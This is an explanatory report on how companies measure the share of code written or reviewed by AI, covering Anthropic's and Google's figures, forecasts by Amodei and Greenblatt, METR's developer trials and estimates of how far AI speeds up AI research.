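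The models differ in how easily software can improve itself. In Davidson's model, better software directly speeds up further research, and by default efficiency can rise a trillion-fold. In GATE, software improves only as fast as investment in research allows, and efficiency can rise no more than 10,000-fold, so takeoff is slower. According to the AI Futures Project, the creators of both models don't claim that the models predict well what happens after full automation.

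These models, Kwa's, and the AI Futures Model all need the share of *tasks* that AI can do, while companies publish the share of *lines* that AI writes. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose that, without AI, a team would spend 50 hours a month writing 900 lines of routine code and 50 hours finding faults in training runs, which requires another 100 lines. If AI takes over all the routine code, it writes 90% of the lines but does only half of the work. By Kwa's rule, the team then works twice as fast, but using the share of lines in the same formula would give a tenfold speedup.

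The share of AI-written lines can also rise without AI taking over any of the old work. If the team still writes its 1,000 lines by hand and AI adds 9,000 lines of small tools that nobody would otherwise have written, the share is again 90%. The share can understate AI's contribution too. If an AI traces a fault overnight and fixes it by changing one line, it has done work that would take a person a day, but the share barely changes.

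According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of Anthropic's approved code exceeded 80% in May 2026, but in August AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The second figure isn't the share of coding tasks either, because it covers much more than coding and allows for some human direction. But it is closer to the input to Kwa's model, for which he assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January.

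Confusing the two shares can change a forecast by years. In the rough calculation for Kwa's model, starting from 80% of research tasks instead of 37.5% cuts the time to reach 99% from almost six years to about three and a half.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a standard list of the tasks in AI research, similar to O\*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. Surveys could then ask researchers how much AI speeds up each task. Companies could also sort records of how their staff use AI into categories such as writing the code for an experiment or deciding which experiment to run next. Forecasters could then see whether AI was taking over decisions about which experiments to run or only writing more of the code.

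## What does it mean that AI wrote 90% of the code?

The AI-written share is the amount of code that AI wrote divided by the total amount of code, but companies measure both amounts differently. To measure AI-written code, a company might count the suggestions that programmers accept as they type, or everything that an AI agent writes, and it has to decide how to treat lines that a person edits afterwards. To measure total code, it might count typed characters, merged lines, pull requests (sets of changes submitted for merging), or all code that anyone runs, including scripts that run once. Two companies that do the same work in the same way can therefore report very different shares.

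### One day's code, counted three ways

Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines of code in a day. An AI agent wrote 500 of them, which nobody changed, and another 100 that a programmer then edited. Programmers wrote 250 by hand. A program that doesn't use AI generated the last 150, which list the software packages the project uses. The team also ran 2,150 lines of scripts that it never merged, mostly to plot results, and AI wrote 2,100 of those.

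| What the team counts | Calculation | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines that AI wrote and nobody edited, out of all merged lines | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
| Merged lines that AI wrote, edited or not, out of merged lines that AI or people wrote | 600 / 850 | 71% |
| The same, with scripts added to both amounts | 2,700 / 3,000 | 90% |

All three ways of counting are reasonable, but scripts make up more than two thirds of the last count, so it mostly measures who writes the scripts.

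Counting pull requests would give different figures again. Suppose the merged lines came in ten pull requests, and AI wrote at least part of nine and all of four. The team could say that AI contributed to 90% of its pull requests or that AI wrote 40% of them.

### How Google and Anthropic count

In a June 2024 post on its research blog, Google calculated AI's share of code by dividing the number of characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total they accepted or typed. A programmer who accepts 3,000 characters and types 3,000 has a share of 50%, which was about Google's own figure at the time. But in October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. The share is unlikely to have halved in four months, so the two figures presumably measured different things.

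Google has since reported 50% and then 75%, up from 25%. These figures show a trend only if Google counted the same way each time. The 2024 formula suits a tool that completes lines, but when an agent writes a whole file, nobody accepts a suggestion or types anything, so Google needs a different formula.

According to a footnote, Anthropic's May 2026 figure of more than 80% is the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers this conservative because its system misses some of Claude's lines, and because the remaining lines include automatically generated code that people didn't write either. Anthropic doesn't explain how it treats lines that Claude wrote and a person then changed. If edited lines count as AI's, this method gives the imaginary team 60%.

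According to the same footnote, Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. Journalists picked different numbers from the same report. The Decoder ran the headline *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, and The Next Web ran *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Amodei's forecast

The best-known forecast of this number came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and make the overall design decisions. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

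In September, at the end of the six months, Amodei put AI's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%". He said people had thought the forecast was wrong because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams but not uniformly. Various articles reported the 90% as a figure for the whole company.

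Ryan Greenblatt disputed the 90% figure in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He believed AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams and about 50% across the company. If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts run once, he thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. His estimates rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which readers cannot check.

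Amodei had set no criteria for judging the forecast, so Greenblatt wrote his own. He charitably read the forecast as covering only Anthropic, though he thought it could reasonably have meant all professional software engineering, which would make it much less accurate. He counted the kinds of code that Anthropic's staff write or could plausibly have written, and probably only code added to the company's codebases, which would exclude scripts that nobody merges. He also left out code that models write during their own training and data that AI produces in bulk for training.

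Under these criteria, code counts even if nobody would have bothered to write it without AI, as long as it's the kind of work people might do. Greenblatt's example is a web page for viewing the results of experiments.

Greenblatt concluded that the forecast had failed. He interpreted it as a median of about four and a half months with a 65% chance of success within six, and more than seven months had passed. He guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, which would require him to have put the chance of missing the six-month deadline a little above 70%, slightly more than twice the 35% that Amodei's forecast implied. At those odds, one missed deadline is only weak evidence against a forecaster. Greenblatt was more concerned that Amodei had not clearly admitted the miss.

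### What the dispute teaches forecasters

Greenblatt expected the share to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, about nine to fifteen months after his forecast. It is hard to tell whether he was right. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 was above 80%, but its total includes automatically generated lines, and Greenblatt's criteria do not settle how to treat those. If Claude wrote 82% of merged lines and ordinary programs generated 10%, Claude's share of the rest would be 82/90, or 91%, and his estimate would have come true. If ordinary programs generated hardly any lines, the share was still below 90%.

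Amodei's forecast was too early on either count. If Anthropic didn't pass 90% until its own figures did, it took between 14 and 20 months.

A forecast like this needs to specify whose code it covers, how it counts edited and generated lines, and which published figure will decide the result. Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the share in a formal document such as a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, because such documents are checked more carefully than a remark in an interview. He also asked for forecasts of more meaningful things over the next 3 to 12 months, such as which kinds of software task AI will be able to do on its own. He worried that criticism like his could discourage company leaders from making specific predictions, so he promised to praise those who made them.

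### Which of Anthropic's figures can be compared?

Anthropic's staff have continued to make looser claims. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that Cherny put the share of code written by AI across the company at "pretty much 100%". But a company spokesperson told her it was between 70% and 90%.

The next figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which states that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, a modification or a set of changes. It also doesn't make clear how much of the code reaches production without human corrections. Anthropic acknowledges in it that third parties have not verified several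 of its operating metrics. The prospectus deserves more trust than an interview because investors can sue over misleading statements in it, but the June footnote is more precise about what the company counted.

The latest figure, more than 90% of merged code, dates from November. Pistillo and colleagues take it from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

All the figures in the table except Greenblatt's come from Anthropic or its staff.

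| Period | Share | What it covers | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | low single digits | merged lines | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | code written at Anthropic, not defined further | Amodei |
| October 2025 | about 50% | merged lines | Greenblatt (estimate) |
| January 2026 | "pretty much 100%" | not defined | Cherny |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | not defined | company spokesperson |
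| May 2026 | over 80% | merged lines attributed to Claude | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | over 90% | "contributions", not defined | stock-market prospectus |
| November 2026 | over 90% | merged code | Anthropic |

It is very unlikely that the share really fell between January and May 2026, although the figures in the table do when read from top to bottom. The rows for merged code make a more believable series, rising from almost nothing to about 50%, then 80%, then 90% in under two years. Even these rows may not be exactly comparable. If Anthropic became better at attributing lines to Claude between May and November, the measured share would have risen without Claude writing any more of the code.

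Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, and Salesforce gave a similar figure. Anthropic's share had been in the low single digits two months earlier. Microsoft's programmers were probably not using AI ten times as heavily as an AI company's staff, so much of the gap must come from differences in how the companies define AI-written code.

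### Surveys and public code

Surveys can at least cover many companies with the same question. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports that AI wrote 27.4% of code in the first quarter of 2026 and 51.9% in the second. The second-quarter figure is based on more than 400 companies. DX, a firm that studies developer productivity, counts code that AI generated "without major human rewrites", and the developers themselves estimate the share.

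DX warns that these answers could be too low where agents work entirely on their own, or too high where developers think their employer judges them by how much they use AI. It also doubts that people are measuring lines of code when they answer, and treats the result as an estimate of how much coding work developers delegate to AI.

DX averages the answers within each company, so a developer who produces a lot of code counts no more than one who produces little. Suppose nine developers each write 100 lines, 30% of them with AI, and a tenth produces 5,000 lines, 95% of them with AI. The average answer is 36.5%, but AI wrote 85% of the lines. DX's figure could easily be well below the share the same companies would get by counting merged lines.

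Counting lines can exaggerate AI's share of the work, because AI tends to write longer code. Over the year to June 2026, the median pull request at these companies grew from 44 to 72 lines, and DX attributes this partly to AI's wordiness. If AI did half of a team's jobs, and used 72 lines for each job that a person could do in 44, it would write 62% of the lines.

Researchers can also examine public code directly. Nolan mentions a study in *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions by American programmers on GitHub, and a smaller share in other countries. The researchers used a classifier, a program trained to tell AI-written code from human code, so the result depends on the classifier's accuracy rather than on anyone's memory or honesty. If a classifier misses 20% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, the measured share would be 5%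 when AI wrote nothing and about 73% when AI wrote 90%. Researchers can correct for known error rates, but these may change as new models write in new styles. The 29% also probably describes a time well before the study appeared in January 2026, because journal articles take months to publish.

Some AI tools label their own work, which makes it easier to count, but the percentage still depends on which total is used. According to The Next Web, Claude Code produces 2.6 million commits a week on GitHub, or 4.5% of all public commits, which implies about 58 million public commits a week. The same article gives a total of 275 million a week for GitHub as a whole, which would make Claude Code's share just under 1%. If both figures are right, the larger total presumably includes private code.

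### What an average hides

A single figure for a whole company can hide large differences between its projects. Suppose a company has ten codebases of equal size, of which nine are web applications written entirely by AI and one is for training its models and written entirely by hand. The company can truthfully report that AI wrote 90% of its code, even though AI wrote none of the code that matters most to its research.

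Greenblatt's estimates for October 2025 imply that the share of AI-written code varied widely between teams at Anthropic. If teams where AI wrote 90% of the code produced a third of the company's merged code, AI must have written only 30% of the other teams' code for the overall share to be 50%. Nobody outside the company knows which teams had the higher share. A forecaster interested in faster AI research would want the figure for the teams that write training code, and would learn little from the figure for the team that maintains the website.

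An average can also make automation look less advanced than it is. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may still be slightly involved in most of a company's work while AI leads every task in one line of research. AI could then be improving itself in that area without the average showing it. They propose that companies report the level of automation for each type of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

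### Who benefits from a high share?

AI companies sell coding tools, and a high share of AI-written code makes those tools look good. Infobae, citing the outlet AI News Today, says the figure in Anthropic's prospectus also serves as advertising because it shows Claude Code doing nearly all of Anthropic's engineering. The listing gave Anthropic another reason to impress. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and it published the 80% figure days later. Amodei also had a forecast to defend, and Greenblatt thinks he had an incentive to imply that AI was progressing faster than it was.

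However, Anthropic showed some restraint in its June report. It used the lower of the two available figures as its main one, explained how it had counted, and warned that lines of code measure quantity over quality. The incentive seems to have affected interviews more than formal publications, as Greenblatt expected.

A company can also raise the share without misreporting anything. Greenblatt notes that employees may use AI as much as possible to learn how to get the most from it, or to test their own company's product. DX lists orders from management as one reason for the rise in its survey. A programmer who could fix a line in seconds may ask an agent to do it instead, which raises the share even if the work takes longer. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for how many lines they produce, which removes one of these pressures but not the others.

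### Near 100%, the number stops moving

The share cannot exceed 100%, so it becomes less informative as it approaches that limit. Nolan reported in January 2026 that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. In October, InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) again gave roughly 90%. Both figures are rounded, so the share may have grown by a few points, but Claude's performance and Anthropic's use of it grew far more over roughly the same period. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points to 76% in the six months to May, as judged by another copy of Claude. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

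A forecaster might try to get around the limit by tracking the part that AI did not write. When AI's share rises by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, the remainder shrinks tenfold. This would work if people had written the remainder.

Judging by the volume of code at Anthropic, the share not attributed to Claude reveals little about how much people still write. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If people had written the 20% not attributed to Claude, each would have been producing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024, when AI wrote very little of the code. For the third quarter, the prospectus gives an average of more than 45 times the 2024 volume, and a tenth of that is more than 4.5 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. People who now mostly direct and review AI are not typing several times as much as before, so either Claude's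 share is far above 90%, or most of the remainder is generated code and lines that Anthropic failed to attribute to Claude.

Even a perfectly measured share of 100% would not show that a company had automated coding. Cherny said in January that he had opened 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude, but he still checks what AI writes for him. Anthropic expects that once AI's code is as good as its staff's, they will stop writing code and spend their time reviewing it. A company could therefore report 100% long before it had an automated coder, and the share would still be 100% when it got one.

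## How much faster is a team whose code is mostly written by AI?

When AI writes 90% of a company's code, people still have to explain the work, check the results and do the parts of research that aren't coding, so the company isn't necessarily ten times as fast as before. The speedup depends on factors that the share of AI-written code doesn't measure. Measurements and estimates range from a slowdown to a 12-fold speedup.

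### Why people track the share

A company can easily calculate the share of its code written by AI from its codebase records, as often as it likes. An experiment with programmers takes months, and better AI models may be released before the results are. The share of merged code written by AI is also hard to raise unless the AI is somewhat competent. Reviewers usually send back code that fails its tests or that nobody can follow, so an AI that wrote plausible nonsense could produce many scripts but few merged lines.

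Ryan Greenblatt disputed Amodei's claim of 90%, but he wrote in his post for Redwood Research that AI's share of merged lines has some predictive value and might be worth tracking because it is easier to measure than the speedup itself.

His main objection is that nobody knows how to convert the share into a speedup. He guessed in 2025 that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. A reader replied that anything below fourfold would be surprising. Good companies hold their developers responsible for what they merge, the reader argued, so a smaller gain would mean that the quality of Anthropic's code had fallen a long way.

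The reader's argument is sound for code that people would have written anyway. But reviewers who check only whether a program is correct and tidy will approve some programs that are hardly worth having.

### From a share to a speedup

Suppose that a team has a fixed list of jobs. When it works entirely by hand, coding takes a fraction *c* of its time. AI then takes over a fraction *s* of the coding. For each piece that AI writes, people spend *k* times as long on explaining the task, reading the result and correcting it as they would have spent on writing the piece themselves. Amdahl's law then gives:

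speedup = 1 / [(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *s*) + *c*·*s*·*k*]

The expression in square brackets is the time the team now needs, as a fraction of what it needed before. It adds up the time people spend on work other than coding, on writing code by hand, and on AI-written code.

In the table, coding takes 40% of the team's time and AI writes 90% of the code. The values are only illustrative.

| Human effort per AI-written piece (*k*) | Time for 100 hours of old work | Speedup of coding alone | Speedup of the whole job |
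|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 hours | 10x | 1.56x |
| 0.5 | 82 hours | 1.8x | 1.22x |
| 1 | 100 hours | 1x | 1x |
| 1.5 | 118 hours | 0.7x | 0.85x |

The team could report a share of 90% in every row, including the last, where it would be better off without AI.

Once the share of AI-written code is high, raising it further adds little speed. If *k* is 0.5, raising the share from 90% to 100% increases the speedup of the whole job from 1.22x to 1.25x. Keeping the share at 90% and halving *k* to 0.25 increases it to 1.37x. A new model that made fewer mistakes could therefore save the team a good deal of time without changing the share.

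Outsiders know little about *k*, and it surely varies from job to job. The Next Web reports that a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some written context and access to the computing cluster, and Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken people two to three days. Even if the engineer watched the whole time, *k* was only about 0.1. However, companies tend to publish their best cases. Pistillo and colleagues also quote Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Some of those people may have gone home, but the figure suggests that human attention is scarcer than AI's ability to write code.

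As in Kwa's model, the share that goes into the formula has to be a share of the work and not of the lines.

### Code that nobody would have written

When code takes less effort to write, teams add jobs to their list and write more code. The formula then no longer applies, because there is no record of how long the added jobs took without AI.

Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines of code a day, and AI then adds 900 more. The AI-written share is 90%, however much the AI's lines are worth. If each is worth a tenth as much as one of hers, the day's code is worth 100 + 900/10 = 190 of her lines, or 1.9 times as much as before. If each is worth as much as one of hers, the day's code is worth ten times as much as before, and if the AI's lines are worth nothing, the value is unchanged.

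The example so far assumes that the AI's lines take none of her time. If she instead spends a third of the day directing and checking AI, she writes only about 67 lines by hand. The value of the day's code falls to about 1.57 times the original, while the AI-written share rises to 93%.

The extra code is still useful even if each line has low value, and most managers would welcome a gain of 1.9x, or even 1.57x. But the gain comes from work that wasn't valuable enough to do by hand, so a forecaster who counts that work at full value will overestimate the gain.

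### Eight times as many lines

Merged code per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic itself warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality. For every line an engineer merged in 2024, there are now seven more. If each added line is worth a tenth of an old one, the engineer's code is worth 1.7 times as much as before, and if each is worth half, 4.5 times as much. Part of the increase could also come from wordier code. If Claude uses 72 lines where a person would use 44, as the growth in pull request size in DX's survey might suggest, eight times the lines amounts to about five times the working software.

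There is some evidence against a large discount for quality. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's staff rated Claude's code "somewhat worse" than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026. But they were presumably judging how well Claude wrote the code, not whether anyone needed it.

Eight times as much useful code would make research less than eight times as fast. Economists often assume that two inputs can partly replace each other, and that output grows with the square root of each when they matter equally. If code and everything else a researcher does are two such inputs, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research per person. Five times the code gives about 2.2 times. The gain is smaller if code is less able to replace the other work.

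Anthropic's next figure, for the third quarter, was an average of more than 45 times the 2024 volume, which shows how much faster code volume can grow than research output. The two figures may not be comparable, since a few engineers who each run many agents could raise the average far above what is typical. But even if research output had grown only with the square root of code volume, each researcher would have become more than twice as productive within about three months, which would be hard to believe without other evidence.

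### METR's trials

Experimenters can time whole tasks to avoid having to judge how much each line of code matters. In two trials run by METR (2026), experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

The first trial used the AI tools available from February to June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. If AI wrote half of the code in those tasks, *k* was about 1.4, meaning that getting usable code from AI took about 40% longer than writing it by hand.

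That result is now out of date because the tools have improved greatly. It is still a reason to be cautious about surveys, since the developers were wrong even about whether AI helped.

The second trial began in August 2025 with ten developers from the first and 47 new ones. They had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
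|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | original group | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| From August 2025 | ten from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the trial.

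Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part in METR's study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer held back issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

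A trial can miss most of the gain from AI if developers keep a few tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes eight of them 1.1 times as fast and two of them ten times as fast. With AI, all ten take about 75 hours instead of 100, a speedup of 1.34x. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of METR's trial, METR measures a speedup of 1.1x.

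The study also had smaller problems. One developer finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on something else, and could not tell how many hours to record for each.

METR believes these gaps affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the error. But the missing people may be the heaviest users of AI, whom forecasters most want to know about. One alternative design METR is considering is to have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. Another is to assign fixed tasks, but this would test people on work they had not chosen.

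Both trials measured coding on existing open-source projects. Even a precise result would have to be put through the rest of the formula to support any conclusion about AI research.

### What OpenAI's engineers merge in a day

Epoch AI looked for a speedup without asking anyone to give up AI, by studying 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Three AI models read each change these contributors merged and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to make it alone and without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate for each change and added up the hours for each person on each day.

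| Quarter | Days on which someone contributed | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours' work in a day by hand, and doing it in an eight-hour day means working at three times the normal speed. Days with that much work were still rare in the spring of 2026, but about eight times as common as in late 2025. The figure for the first quarter is based on only 101 days, so the apparent dip after it may be noise.

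The trend in these estimates is more reliable than their level. The three models' estimates ranked the changes by size in nearly the same order, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates are double the true figure, a "24-hour" day contains 12 hours' work, which a determined engineer can do without help. Epoch also divides the hours for each change evenly among the days on which its author saved work on it, so if someone worked for three days and saved everything on the last, all the hours would be counted on that day.

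Epoch treats its result as an upper bound on the time AI saves, because without AI these engineers would have built less, or something simpler, rather than spend 24 hours reproducing the same change. The models were told to judge difficulty, not length, which should limit the effect of padding, but no one can tell from an estimate of hours whether a feature was worth building.

The contributors also build a coding tool at an AI company, and few programmers are likely to use AI more than they do. Yet by the models' estimates, 75% of their days in the last quarter contained less than 12 hours' work. That is hard to reconcile with a typical tenfold speedup in merged code, but it is consistent with a speedup of 1.5 or 2 times.

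### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the pace of progress relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Automated research must plausibly be the cause of the doubling, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's position changed within about three months. In the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez recounts that the company's August risk report put its models below the threshold. According to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in late September. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7x. At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

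METR thinks the August conclusion may already have been wrong. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

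METR published its own estimate on the same day as that review, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, counts of merged code and about 15 interviews. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is a doubling, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3.

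Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's 1.9x is higher than the 1.7x in the Haiku card because METR included unreleased models. Zvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

The comparison also depends on the earlier rate. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9, but it falls below 1.5 if a normal year would have been 13 points. This matters for Anthropic's threshold, which refers to the fastest sustained rate of the earlier period, whereas METR compares the present with all of March 2024 to October 2025.

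The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, so it may overstate progress on other work. But METR also lists reasons the index could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have recently increased again.

AI progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and were invented by people. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when Anthropic's progress accelerated in late 2025.

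METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, partly because it ruled out other explanations. Rodriguez explains that these other factors might have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for a year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

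Anthropic has probably sped up substantially. METR's best guess is a doubling, but a 1.5x speedup would fit most of the public evidence.

### Could faster coding explain a doubling?

Cotra works out how much faster researchers would have to be if AI alone had doubled the pace of progress. Suppose training compute and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and compute still contributes one because its growth has not accelerated. For total progress to double to four units, algorithms have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a speedup of anywhere from two to three times.

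Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, research speed grows with the square root of labour, and researchers have to be four to nine times as fast. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at its new rate. Cotra's final estimate is about ten, but it is very uncertain.

She points out that this is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October. But the 12x comes from informal Slack polls, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

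The same steps also work in reverse, starting with the team whose AI writes 90% of the code. If people spend half as long on each AI-written piece as they would writing it themselves, the whole job goes 1.22 times as fast. The square root of that is 1.10, so algorithms improve about 10% faster. Compute also contributes to progress and hasn't accelerated, so AI capabilities as a whole improve only 5–7% faster. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, capabilities would improve 15–19% faster.

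Automated coding therefore comes nowhere near doubling the pace of AI progress if the list of jobs stays fixed. If METR is right about Anthropic, Anthropic's researchers must also be running worthwhile experiments that they would never have attempted when code took longer to write, or AI must be helping with the rest of their work. METR's interviews give some support to the second possibility, because staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. In June, however, Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgment when Claude had to choose its own goals, in both engineering and research.

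The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose past 90% over the same year, which correctly suggested that research was speeding up, but not by how much. Greenblatt had expected such a share to make engineers less than twice as productive, while Cotra now estimates the speedup of Anthropic's researchers at around tenfold.

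## Is the share of code reviewed by AI a better sign?

When AI writes nearly all of a company's code, most of the coding work left to people is checking it. An automated coder would have to take over the checking too, so the share of code that AI reviews might be a better sign of the milestone than the share it writes. But companies can mean several things by "reviewed by AI", and people may stop reviewing code for reasons largely unrelated to how good the AI is.

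### What code review is for

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it joins the shared codebase. The reviewer may find faults the author missed. Review also spreads knowledge, because at least two people then know how that part of the program works. It assigns responsibility too, because a named person has approved the change and colleagues know whom to ask if it breaks.

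*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites earlier research on two of these functions, which found that participation in reviews predicts the number of defects after a release, and that reviewers say their main difficulty is understanding the change.

Programmers used to be able to keep up with reviewing each other's code because reading it was faster than writing it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls this a happy accident. With coding agents, people can now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. If a programmer spends an hour a day reviewing a colleague's code and the colleague starts producing eight times as much, as Anthropic's engineers did, the reviewing takes the whole working day. OpenClaw, an open-source project, had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting in February, according to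 Ronacher (2026) in *The Final Bottleneck*. A team in this position can accept fewer changes, read them less carefully, or have AI review them.

### With a person, or instead of one?

AI may review a change alongside a person or instead of one. Some changes merge with no review. The table shows how three imaginary companies handle 100 changes each.

| Company | AI and a person review | Only AI reviews | Only a person reviews | Nobody reviews | AI-reviewed share |
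|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| C | 30 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 30% |

Companies A and B can both report that AI reviews all their code, even though people still review every change at A and fewer than half at B. People review 40 changes at both B and C, but B relies on its AI reviewer for the rest, while C merges the rest unchecked.

Microsoft resembled company A in the summer of 2025. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025), an AI assistant was helping to review over 90% of the company's pull requests, or more than 600,000 a month. It was one reviewer among others, and whoever submitted a change decided whether to accept its suggestions. About three months earlier, Microsoft's chief executive had said AI was generating about 30% of the company's code. The AI-reviewed share can therefore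 pass 90% while people still write most of the code, which makes it a worse sign of an automated coder than the AI-written share.

The share of code reviewed by AI rises early because an AI reviewer is easy to add and does little harm as long as people make the decisions. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that more than 12,000 organisations run its Copilot reviewer automatically on every pull request. Each could claim a share of 100%, even though Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews.

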